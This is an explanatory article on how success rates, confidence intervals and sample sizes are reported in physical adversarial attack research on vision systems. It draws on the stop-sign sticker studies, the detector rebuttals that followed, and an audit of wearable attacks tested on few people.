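# Trial counts, statistical reporting and selective demonstration in physical adversarial attack research

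## What a physical attack success rate measures and how uncertain it is

A physical adversarial attack changes a real object or scene to make a perception system (software that interprets camera images) commit an error. The change might be a sticker on a road sign, a pattern on a shirt or a decal on a car roof. The object made to carry the attack is called the artefact. A digital attack instead alters image data in software. Both kinds grew out of the discovery that small, deliberately computed changes to an image can make a neural network misread it. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) covers 69 papers on physical attacks, the earliest from 2016.

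Physical attacks usually target classifiers or detectors. A classifier names what an image shows, and an attack on it succeeds when the name is wrong. A detector draws labeled boxes around the objects it finds, and an attack on it usually counts as a success when it draws no box around a particular object, such as a person or car.

In most tests, researchers compute a pattern, print or build it, fix it to the object, photograph or film the object from several distances and angles, run the model on the images and count the errors. The pattern degrades during this process, and Wang and colleagues list the causes as the printer's colour shift and noise, then light, shadow, occlusion, rotation and bending cloth. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) name three limits on decals for vehicles seen from above that a purely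 digital test can ignore: a printer reproduces only some colours, a vehicle has only so much flat panel, and a camera at altitude blurs fine detail.

Physical trials are slow because somebody has to make the artefact, find a road or a car park, wait for the weather, drive or walk past, and go back to the start. A digital test of the same pattern can run through thousands of images unattended. Robotics has the same problem. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot control programs, researchers usually run 10 to 60 hardware trials and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Papers on physical attacks frequently include fewer trials.

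### Successes out of what

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of eligible attempts. It depends on both the attack and how researchers count successes and eligible attempts.

In a hypothetical test, three people wear copies of the same adversarial shirt. A car with a camera drives toward each of them four times, and each drive yields 50 frames, ten at each of five distances. When the three wear plain shirts, the detector finds them in every frame. Without this clean baseline, the other results would mean little. With the adversarial shirts, the detector misses the first person in 180 of 200 frames, including every frame of three drives. It misses the second in 150 frames but always finds them at the closest distance. It misses the third in only 30 frames, all at the farthest distance.

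| One attempt is | It succeeds if the detector misses the person in | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| a frame | that frame | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| a position (one person at one distance) | more than half the frames there | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| a drive | every frame of the drive | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| a wearer | every frame of all four drives | 0 of 3 (0%) |

These figures are all valid, and which one matters depends on what the camera is for. A surveillance system that misses a man for 49 frames and detects him in the fiftieth has, for many purposes, succeeded. The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that a failure persists over time, as well as a rate per frame. For a braking system, one eventual detection may not be enough, because a detection that comes only at the closest distance may be too late.

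Published figures use a mix of these denominators. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, one team showed a pattern on a screen attached to a car and reported that the detector missed the car in 90% of video frames. Another stuck a patch on a toy car and reported success on 95.9% of the photographs. A third made an adversarial licence plate and reported a 76.9% fall in detection performance, which is not a success rate. These three figures measure different quantities, so they can't be compared directly. A success rate can also be based on very few people. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), the researchers filmed two people turning in circles in adversarial clothing, took many evenly spaced frames from the video, and computed the percentage in which the attack worked.

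Papers differ on which images are eligible to be counted. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar target recognition, counts only images that the model reads correctly without the attack. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, divides by all adversarial examples. The difference is small when the model is accurate but can be large when it isn't. If a model already misreads 50 of 100 photographs, and a sticker makes it misread 10 of the other 50, the first rule gives 10 of 50, or 20%, while the second can give 60 of 100, or 60%.

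The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Researchers usually score detectors by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Under the common threshold of 0.5, a detector that finds the person but draws a box with an overlap of 0.4 counts as fooled. *UV-Attack* (2025), another paper on evading person detectors, argues that this threshold made earlier attacks look stronger than they were, and reports results at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.5 instead.

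Readers can interpret a percentage only if they know its counts, its unit and its success rule. Even when a paper gives all three, it may still be unclear how much a handful of attempts can show.

### Intervals for a handful of trials

The standard model assumes that each of n trials succeeds independently with the same probability p, the attack's true success rate under the test conditions. The chance of exactly k successes is then the binomial probability C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. The researcher estimates p from k and n. A 95% confidence interval for p is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, would produce a range containing the true p in 95% of them.

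The textbook recipe, which statisticians call the Wald interval, takes the observed rate p̂ = k/n and adds and subtracts a margin based on the normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With ten successes in ten drives, p̂ is 1, so 1 − p̂ is 0, the margin is 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. One success in one drive gives the same interval. The formula estimates the spread from the results themselves, so when they all agree, the estimated spread is zero. Zero successes likewise give an interval from 0% to 0%. If an attack works 95% of the time, ten drives will produce ten successes in about 60% of cases, and the interval will then exclude the true rate. An interval labelled 95% would therefore contain the true rate in only about 40% of cases.

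The textbook interval is also unreliable when the true rate is far from 0% or 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed how often the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate and found that this varies erratically with the number of trials. For a true rate of 50%, it is 95.1% at 17 trials, 90.4% at 18 and only 91.9% at 40, although 40 trials satisfy the usual textbook conditions for using the formula. They call the interval too risky to use. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the same advice for AI testing (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation). They simulated many small tests of language models with known true scores. Even with 100 data points, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and on a real benchmark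 of 20 questions some intervals extended past 100% while others had zero width. Many AI papers report no interval at all. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of more than 400 AI benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

There are two well-known repairs. The Wilson interval asks which true rates p would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes the standard error from the candidate p instead of from p̂. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

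(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

The term z²/(4n) under the root keeps the interval's width above zero when every trial has the same outcome. For n successes in n trials, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + 3.84).

The exact interval, also named after Clopper and Pearson, skips the normal approximation and works with the binomial probabilities themselves. Its lower end is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a chance of only 2.5%; its upper end is the value at which k or fewer would. When every trial succeeds, this becomes simple. The chance of n successes in n trials is pⁿ, so the lower end solves pⁿ = 0.025, which gives

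lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

and the upper end is 100%.

| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100–100% | 20.7–100% | 2.5–100% |
| 5 of 5 | 100–100% | 56.6–100% | 47.8–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72.2–100% | 69.2–100% |
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 88.6–100% | 88.4–100% |
| 8 of 10 | 55.2–104.8% | 49.0–94.3% | 44.4–97.5% |
| 40 of 50 | 68.9–91.1% | 67.0–88.8% | 66.3–90.0% |
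| 800 of 1,000 | 77.5–82.5% | 77.4–82.4% | 77.4–82.4% |

An attack that works half the time will succeed in five out of five trials once in every 32 experiments on average, which is often enough that the exact interval for that result still includes 50%. After ten successes out of ten, a true rate of 70% is still just inside the interval. In the rows at 80%, one interval runs from under half to nearly 100% while another extends only two and a half points either side, so a reader who sees only "80%" cannot tell how precise the estimate is.

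Statisticians disagree about which interval to use instead. For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval (or a Bayesian relative of it). They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it usually contains the true rate more often than its nominal level requires, which makes it wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues agree. This seems right for routine use at moderate n, and the table shows that from ten trials on, the two intervals seldom differ by enough to change a conclusion. With very few trials, the difference can matter. With one trial and a true rate of 20%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only when the trial fails, so its coverage is 80% rather than the nominal 95%. Physical attack papers tend to have few trials and success rates near 0% or 100%, so for them the exact interval's guarantee of at least nominal coverage is probably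 worth the extra width. Arawjo's software is stricter and prints no statistics for fewer than 15 data points.

Neither calculation is hard to include. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics paper with ten trials per condition, lists the Wilson interval for each possible count from 0 to 10 in eleven rows, so readers can look up the interval for any result in the paper. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, gives the exact lower limit for 20 successes in 20 trials, 83.2%. *RoboLab* (2026), a robotics benchmark that also runs ten trials per task, reports that the margin of error near a 50% success rate is about ±30 percentage points, and that reducing it to ±10 takes about 100 trials.

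If the test was sound, one success shows that the attack can work. This is an existence claim, and it needs no confidence interval. A rate claim is about how often the attack works, and one success in one drive gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%. Much of the trouble with this literature comes from treating evidence that an attack can work as evidence of how often it does.

### When no trial succeeds

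The mirror image is an attack that never works. An observed rate of 0% does not mean a true rate of 0%, and here the natural question is one-sided: how high could the true rate still be? If it is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 25.9%, with 95% confidence. The limit falls to 9.5% if it fails in all of thirty trials, and to 3.0% for a hundred. For a large number of trials n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It first became popular in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events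 that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples of more than 30 patients. For ten trials, it gives 30% instead of 25.9%.

This limit puts the whole 5% on one side, whereas the table above puts 2.5% at each end. For ten failures in ten trials, the upper limit is 25.9% under the one-sided convention and 30.8% under the two-sided one. Either is defensible, as long as the paper states which it used.

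The bound is useful because it lets readers compare a null result with other results. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect in the physical test of their decals. They reported an upper bound of 13.3% on the success rate and noted that this does not exclude the 12.1% from their simulation. Without the bound, a reader might well have concluded that the physical test refuted the simulation.

### Frames from the same drive

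Everything so far assumes independent trials, and video frames badly violate that assumption. A camera at 30 frames per second records 300 images in a ten-second drive. Neighbouring frames show the same sticker in the same light from almost the same place, so if the model misreads one, it will very likely misread the next. The independent unit is the smallest one whose outcome is not largely determined by another's, which is often a drive, a wearer or a vehicle, and seldom a frame.

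Survey statisticians worked out the cost of this long ago, for samples that take several people from each household or village. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the correction to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. For n frames, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of frames per drive and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between drives and not within them. If ρ is 0, frames from one drive resemble each other no more than frames from different drives do, and all n count in full. If ρ is 1, each drive is either all success or all failure, and every frame after the first is a copy.

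Suppose a team films two drives of 150 frames each and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 149 × 0.5 = 75.5, so the 300 frames carry about as much information as 300/75.5 ≈ 4 independent observations. The equivalent number is about 19 if ρ is 0.1 and about 2 if ρ is 0.9.

A faster camera adds almost no information. At double the frame rate, the same two drives give 600 frames and an effective sample size of 3.99. As the number of frames grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of drives divided by ρ, here 2/0.5 = 4, but never exceeds it. If the team had spread its 300 frames evenly over ten drives, the same formula would give an effective sample size of about 19.

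Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a similar example from medicine, where 600 snippets of brain recording from 30 people are worth about 48 independent observations at ρ = 0.6. More importantly, they recommend treating the number of people as the sample size for claims about new people, which is safer because ρ is usually not known precisely. With two drives, there is almost no alternative to using the number of drives as the sample size, because two are too few to estimate reliably how much drives vary.

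Kaur warns against using the effective sample size as the trial count in the exact interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends models that represent the clustering directly. The same substitution in the textbook formula can give an impossible interval. For 240 successes in 300 frames from two drives, the textbook margin is ±4.5 percentage points. Correcting for clustering multiplies the margin by the square root of the divisor, √75.5, or about 8.7. The margin becomes ±39 points, and the interval runs from 41% to 119%. The correction shows that the frame-level interval was far too narrow, but it cannot produce a sensible one from two drives. A simpler method is to set a success rule for a whole drive and count drives. If both succeed, the exact interval runs from 15.8% to 100%.

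Even within one dataset, the effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment on documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 clustered rows gave about as much information as 217 independent rows for estimating the median, and 621 for the 95th percentile. So a video might be moderately informative about one threshold of a detector's confidence score and nearly useless about another.

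Drives can also depend on each other. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated through shared set-ups, operators or continuous running, and all three apply to a day of testing on one stretch of road with one driver and one camera. Such a day usually involves only one printed sticker too. This is harmless if the claim is about that sticker, but if the claim is about stickers made by a certain method, the sample size is the number of separately made stickers, which is one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, states the equivalent rule that, for claims about objects a robot has never handled, the sample size is the number of objects, however many times the robot picks each one up.

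Adjusting an attack between attempts also makes it harder to count trials. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Similarly, a team that moves its sticker after every failed drive until a drive succeeds has run one trial. To run a second, it would have to start again from the beginning, or keep the artefact and its placement unchanged and count the drives from then on.

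The numerator and denominator must also refer to the same unit. Kaur found a mismatch in the published report on Anthropic's language model Claude 2. The report gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt. These figures support a rate per prompt, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but the rate per response, which is what a user would encounter, cannot be calculated from them. A physical attack paper has the same problem when it reports the number of successful drives and the number of frames filmed.

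### Bias, which no interval repairs

Confidence intervals account for random error, which is the variation the team would see if it repeated the same test under the same conditions. Bias is a systematic difference between what the test measures and what the claim is about, and it most often comes from choosing easy conditions.

Suppose a sticker fools a classifier 95% of the time when the car approaches slowly and head-on under an overcast sky, and 20% of the time otherwise. If one in ten real approaches meets those easy conditions, the sticker works 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20% = 27.5% of the time overall. A team that tests it 1,000 times, only under the easy conditions, and gets 950 successes would calculate a 95% Wilson interval of 93.5% to 96.2%. That is a precise estimate for the test conditions, but the measured rate is more than three times the rate on the road. Another 9,000 drives under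 the same conditions would narrow the interval without moving it towards 27.5%.

Kaur makes the general point that a result from one distribution of test cases sets no bound on the rate under another unless some further assumption links the two. The cases where harm occurs might be rare in the test and common in use, or the reverse. Baygin and colleagues make the related point that an estimate can be perfectly stable and still measure the wrong quantity, and that repeating the measurement will not fix this.

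Researchers may end up testing in easy conditions without deliberately choosing them, because a car park is safer than a junction and daylight is more convenient than rain. A team that has spent weeks on a pattern will also naturally try it first where it should work. Reporting only the successes adds a worse bias, because the report then misdescribes even the conditions that were tested. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), itself an attack paper, criticizes existing studies for often presenting isolated successes that hide a patch's limits. Tests can also underestimate an attack. A faded print or a badly mounted sticker makes an attack look weaker than a more careful attacker would find it, so a null result from such a test is weak evidence about the method.

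Researchers with a small study can report its result accurately without running more trials if they name the conditions they tested and limit the success rate to those conditions. Ten drives can support the claim "nine of ten slow daylight approaches to one sign", with an exact interval of 55.5% to 99.7%. Claiming "a 90% success rate against road signs" would require drives past other signs and under other conditions.

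## Stickers on a stop sign, tested from fifteen positions and a few drives

The best-known physical attack is a few black and white rectangles stuck to a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues computed the rectangles so that a classifier would read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They reported success in 100% of their photographs from a stationary camera and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, published the final version in 2018, with Eykholt as first author and a slightly different title.

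The team tested two classifiers that work on small pictures of a single sign, 32 pixels on a side. LISA-CNN recognised 17 types of US sign and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB*-CNN recognised German signs plus the US stop sign and labelled 95% correctly. Public accounts went beyond these tests almost immediately. Schneier on Security's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) said that stickers could confuse "the road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars", though the team had tested neither a self-driving car nor a detector.

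### The two stages and the success formula

There was no standard way to test physical attacks in 2017, so the team proposed a two-stage test. In the first stage, they photographed the sign with a phone from 15 fixed positions: five angles at 5 feet, three at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and head-on only at 25, 30 and 40 feet. In the second, they filmed it from a car moving at 0 to 20 mph and scored every tenth frame. The drives took place in a mostly empty car park, where a team member held the sign.

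At each stationary setting, they photographed both the clean sign and the altered one. Write c for a clean photograph, A(c) for the photograph of the altered sign from the same place, f for the classifier's answer, y for the true label and y′ for the label the attacker wants. Then

success rate = (settings where f(c) = y and f(A(c)) = y′) / (settings where f(c) = y)

A position counts toward the attack's score only if the classifier identifies the clean sign correctly there. This keeps ordinary classification errors out of the score. LISA-CNN classified every clean photograph correctly, so its denominators all stayed at 15.

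For the attacks that covered the whole sign with a printed poster, the clean version was also a printed poster, which rules out printing as the cause of the errors. For the graffiti stickers, described below, the clean version was a bare sign. That comparison shows that the classifier works, but it does not show what ordinary stickers of the same size would have done. The formula helps a little here because it requires one particular wrong label, which random clutter is less likely to produce every time.

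### From percentages back to counts

The team gave its stationary results mostly as percentages. With 15 photographs, every percentage is a multiple of about 6.67, so the counts are easy to recover. The full tables, which list the classifier's top two labels for every photograph, confirm these counts.

| Attack | Classifier | Read as the target label | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 78.2–100% |
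| Poster over a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 44.9–92.2% |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 38.4–88.2% |
| Art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 78.2–100% |
| Art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB*-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 51.9–95.7% |

(The art stickers are the black and white rectangles. The graffiti stickers spell out words.)

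These are targeted rates. If any wrong label counts as a success, the right-turn poster goes from 11 to 15, the graffiti from 10 to 11, and the art stickers on the second classifier from 12 to 13.

Converting percentages to counts can also catch mistakes. Evtimov and colleagues wrote that the classifier took the right-turn sign for an "added lane" sign in 33.7% of photographs. No whole number out of 15 gives 33.7%, though five gives 33.3%, and an early version of their table lists five. The later table lists three, or 20%, so the sentence is probably left over from the earlier results. The error changes nothing important, but a reader with only the percentage could not have noticed it.

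### A grid is not a sample

The team chose the settings for the 15 photographs, and a third of them are at 5 feet. The photographs are therefore not independent draws from a population of views, although the intervals in the table were calculated as if they were.

The choice of positions matters most for the graffiti stickers. Four of their five failures were at 5 feet, and the fifth was at 10 feet from a 30° angle. So the stickers worked in one of five photographs at 5 feet and in nine of ten from farther away. The published 66.67% averages these two results, weighted by how many angles the team happened to try at each distance. If the team had taken only the seven head-on photographs, one per distance, the same stickers would have scored six out of seven, or 86%. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how often a passing car would misread the sign, because that depends on how much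 time cars spend at each distance and angle.

I would read the interval of 38.4% to 88.2% only as a rough warning about how little we can conclude from 15 photographs. It is too wide for a repeat of the same test, because much of the variation follows distance and would recur. It is also too narrow to cover other stickers or signs, because all 15 photographs show one set of stickers on one sign.

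The second classifier's three failures follow no such pattern. All were at an angle, but the art stickers failed at 10 feet and 15° and worked at 10 feet and 30°. They also failed at 15 feet and 15° but worked at 20 feet and 15°. In two of the three failures, the classifier output "stop" with confidence of 0.75 and 0.90, so those two were not near misses. With one published result per setting, nobody can tell whether the angle caused the failures or a second photograph from the same spot would have given a different result.

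The perfect scores also include some narrow successes. At 5 feet and 45°, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The formula counts this the same as the poster's 0.93 against 0.01 at 10 feet and 30°.

The art stickers' result of 15 out of 15 came after the team had adjusted them. The team saw that the stickers lost width when software resized pictures taken at steep angles, enlarged the stickers to compensate, and reported the result of what they called the "final test". They credit such adjustments with the reported success rates, but don't give the number or results of the earlier tests. Adjusting stickers between tests is a sensible way to find out whether an attack can work at all, but the result probably overestimates how often stickers made by this method work, since it describes the version that the team kept.

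Readers can make these objections only because Evtimov and colleagues printed the outcome of every photograph. Nobody could have found the weakness at 5 feet with only the 66.67% figure. The team also proposed a test with a clean baseline and a moving car when the field had no agreed test. Many later papers report less than this.

### 33 frames, two recordings

The conference version gives the art stickers' drive-by result as 84.8%, without a frame count. The smallest fraction that rounds to 84.8% is 28/33, so the team scored at least 33 frames, but 39/46, 56/66 and 67/79 also fit. The 2017 version gives the count as 28 of 33.

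The smallest fraction that matches a reported percentage isn't always the actual count. The second classifier's drive-by rate was 87.5%, which could be seven frames out of eight, but the 2017 version gives 28 of 32. A rate of 100% is consistent with any number of frames, and for the poster the number was 37.

Treating the 33 frames as independent gives an exact interval of 68.1% to 94.9%, but they came from two consecutive recordings of the same stickers in the same car park, presumably made within minutes of each other. Every tenth frame was sampled, so at the usual 30 frames per second the 33 frames represent about 11 seconds of video. The gaps make neighbouring frames less alike, since a car at 10 mph moves about five feet between them, but the frames still come from only two drives. If half of the variation in outcomes lies between recordings, the 33 frames are equivalent to fewer than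 four independent observations.

The paper doesn't define when a whole recording counts as a success. If the stickers must fool the classifier in most frames, the art stickers probably succeeded in both recordings, since even five failures in one recording of average length would leave a majority. With only two trials, the true success rate could still be below 20%. If the stickers must fool the classifier in every frame, the art stickers succeeded in at most one recording.

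The team found that the classifier read "stop" in frames from less than about 5 feet, and argued that these failures don't make the attack less severe because a car that close can no longer react. That is a fair point about braking, but it fits badly with the stationary test, where a third of the settings are at 5 feet. If that distance is too close to matter, the graffiti stickers' score should be nine out of ten. An early version of the paper puts the minimum stopping distance at about 5 feet for a car at 10 mph and about 45 feet at 30 mph. At 30 mph, then, all 15 stationary settings are too close to matter, because the farthest is at 40 feet.

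### Who cropped the picture

A classifier of this kind can't find a sign in a street scene, so the image must first be cropped to the sign. In this experiment, the researchers controlled the cropping by hand so that the altered signs would be framed like the clean pictures they had used to compute the attack. A car would rely on software to find the sign, and that software often frames it loosely or off-centre.

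The conference version checks this by replacing the careful crops with pseudo-random ones. The average targeted success rate of the art stickers was then 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB*-CNN, compared with 100% and 80% in the stationary test. The paper gives no counts for these averages, and the 70% can't come from a single pass over 15 photographs, because ten successes would give 66.7% and eleven 73.3%. A crop that led to a wrong label other than the target counts as a failure, so the classifier didn't necessarily read the sign correctly in the remaining cases.

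Cropping changed the result on the first classifier by 30 percentage points, about as much as the difference between the graffiti and the art stickers. This effect is easy to overlook because cropping seems like preparation rather than part of the attack. The team deserves credit for measuring it, but the abstract includes only the figures from the careful crops.

### "No point in significance testing"

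The first published challenge was *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). It argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the attack was supposed to withstand. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original team's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the sign in every photograph shown in the paper. In the videos, they found the altered signs "about as well as the true stop signs", although YOLO missed small, distant signs of either kind. The result held on full-resolution videos, which the original team supplied on request.

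Lu and colleagues reported no detection rates or frame counts. They wrote that the effects were so strong there was "no point in significance testing".

Whether that is right depends on which claim it supports. The remark seems fair if the claim is that the stickers don't hide the sign from detectors in the way that they fool classifiers. If the stickers hid the sign in half of all views, a detector would find it in ten independent views in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. The remark fits poorly with the other claim, that detectors find altered signs about as well as clean ones, because it is odd to call the absence of an effect strong. A drop in the detection rate from 95% to 85% would be hard to notice by watching videos, and even 20 detections in 20 independent views would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 13.9%, with one-sided 95% confidence. Reporting counts and an interval would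 have helped more than an ordinary significance test, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

Some effects are clear enough to need no statistical test, but a complete split between the two groups is not enough to establish that. Suppose a classifier reads the sign correctly in two clean drives and misreads it in two altered drives. If the alteration did nothing and two of the four drives were going to fail anyway, both failures would still land on the altered drives one time in six. With four drives of each kind, the chance of a complete split falls to one in 70. The original drive-by test of the poster had two recordings of each kind. It is convincing evidence that the attack can work because of what we know from outside the test. This classifier rarely misreads a clean stop sign, and nothing about a clean sign would lead it to output the attacker's label 37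 times out of 37.

Shepherd's later summary in *Three Paper Thursday* reports that the attack had a targeted success rate of zero percent against both detectors, a figure that Lu and colleagues never gave. The figure would also mean little, because the detectors could not have labeled any sign "speed limit 45". Their training dataset of everyday objects included stop signs but no speed limit signs.

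Two months later, three of the four critics built signs that did fool detectors, and this time they reported counts. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) drove past three altered signs and a clean one nearby. Faster R-CNN detected the third and most heavily altered sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the clean sign. It detected the first altered sign more often than the clean one, in 121 of 185 frames compared with 109 of 187.

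Their detailed results, split by what was behind the sign, suggest a different explanation:

| Altered sign | Background | Clean sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Trees | 80 of 81 (99%) | 58 of 81 (72%) |
| First | Sky | 29 of 106 (27%) | 62 of 104 (60%) |
| Third | Trees | 71 of 77 (92%) | 13 of 77 (17%) |
| Third | Sky | 80 of 128 (63%) | 65 of 132 (49%) |

(The detailed counts for the first altered sign add up to 120, one fewer than the published total.)

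Against trees, where the detector nearly always found the clean sign, the first alteration lowered detection by 27 percentage points. Against the sky, the detector usually missed the clean sign, probably in part because the clean sign was 20 inches across and the altered one 30. Combining the results from the two backgrounds cancelled out a real effect. The success formula of Evtimov and colleagues is designed to prevent this by excluding settings where the model fails to recognize the clean sign. Video frames aren't independent, so narrow confidence intervals around these percentages would be unjustified, but the counts exposed a problem that someone watching the videos might have missed. Lu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their results and found that success depended most on the detector, then on whether the attack was digital or physical, and then on distance.

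### The reply, first with a video and then with counts

The original team answered in the same month with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which presented new stickers designed for YOLO, several pictures, and one short video in which YOLO found the sign only when the camera was close. The team gave no rates and promised a thorough evaluation later. In a Robohub post, *physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, the team wrote that YOLO missed the sign in "almost all the frames" and warned of a possible crash at an intersection. At this point, both sides had answered each other with footage and qualitative descriptions.

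In the full evaluation, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) filmed a poster and a pair of stickers, indoors and outdoors, starting 30 feet from the sign. They computed both attacks against YOLO v2, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to see whether the attacks carried over. They counted a frame as a success if the detector did not find the stop sign.

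| Detector | Poster, indoors | Stickers, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 156 of 215 (72.6%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence of a physical object that could fool a detector. By the following summer, both teams had made one. The rates are harder to interpret. The abstract gives both of the poster's results against Faster R-CNN but neither of the stickers' results, one of which is the lowest figure in the table. The frame totals for the two detectors also differ (230 and 249 for the outdoor stickers), although both processed the same videos.

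A larger problem is that the paper reports no results for an unaltered sign. The recordings run until the last part of the sign has left the picture, so some frames show only a piece of it, and a detector may well miss even an unaltered sign in some of those. Without a baseline, we can't tell how many of the 47 missed frames in the weakest result were due to the stickers. The team's formula from the year before would have required a comparison with an unaltered sign.

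Each percentage also seems to come from a single recording of several seconds. A preliminary test in the same paper, of stickers meant to make YOLO see stop signs that aren't there, hints at how much a second recording might differ. Eykholt and colleagues made several independent videos of these stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, and the success rate ranged from 25% to 79% of frames. They attributed the variation to sticker size, surroundings and camera movement, and to having put less work into this attack. The disappearing stop sign attack may vary less, but one recording per condition isn't enough to tell.

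Eykholt and colleagues attacked a detector in isolation, whereas a car would combine the detector's output over many frames before deciding whether to brake. They left open whether the attack would still work under those conditions, which other researchers later tested on production cars.

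## Hats, glasses and shirts tested on one to ten people

People differ in height, build, posture and how clothes hang on them, so a wearable attack that works on one person may fail on another. A test on one person can't reveal this. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined the physical tests in seven papers on wearable or hand-held attacks, none of which reported more than ten participants. Advocates who wanted to use such attacks in high-risk settings had approached several of its authors.

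### Seven papers and their sample sizes

The audit covers attacks on systems that detect or recognise people, but not on those that detect objects such as stop signs. It emphasises papers that received wide press coverage, whether or not a journal or conference had published them.

| Artefact | People in the physical test | Details given about them | Press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held patch | Unknown | None | Mashable, The Verge, Business Insider |
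| Cap with infrared lights | 1 | None | Boing Boing, Digital Trends |
| Cap with a printed sticker | 10 | Age, gender | Synced |
| T-shirt | 5 | Gender | VentureBeat |
| Printed clothing | 1 | None | The New Yorker, Mashable, Ars Technica |
| Eyeglass frames | 3 | Age, gender, race | Quartz, Vice |
| Eyewear as a trigger | 5 | None | NPR |

(The last attack tampers with a model's training data so that particular eyewear later triggers an error.)

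The seven papers chosen in this way show how much testing lay behind attacks that the public had heard of. They can't be used to estimate how common small samples are across the field, because journalists may favour work that is better or worse tested than average.

Albert and colleagues complain first that researchers ran their large tests in software and treated the physical test as a demonstration. *Invisible Mask* (2018), the paper on the infrared cap, had only one person wear the cap, for example. Its abstract gives a success rate of over 70% on a large dataset, but that is how often software found an attack that infrared light could reproduce.

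The field's standard formula for attack success rate does not discourage testing on so few people. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 40 papers, uses the number of adversarial examples as the denominator, so a hundred pictures of one person count the same as one picture each of a hundred people.

The audit also found no discussion of consent procedures or formal approval in any of the seven papers. That is slightly too strong, because the eyeglass paper reports approval from Carnegie Mellon University's ethics board for an online survey in which 301 people judged whether pictures of glasses looked real. The approval didn't concern the three people who wore the glasses. The audit's authors suggest that researchers who tested on themselves or their friends may not have thought of these people as study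 participants.

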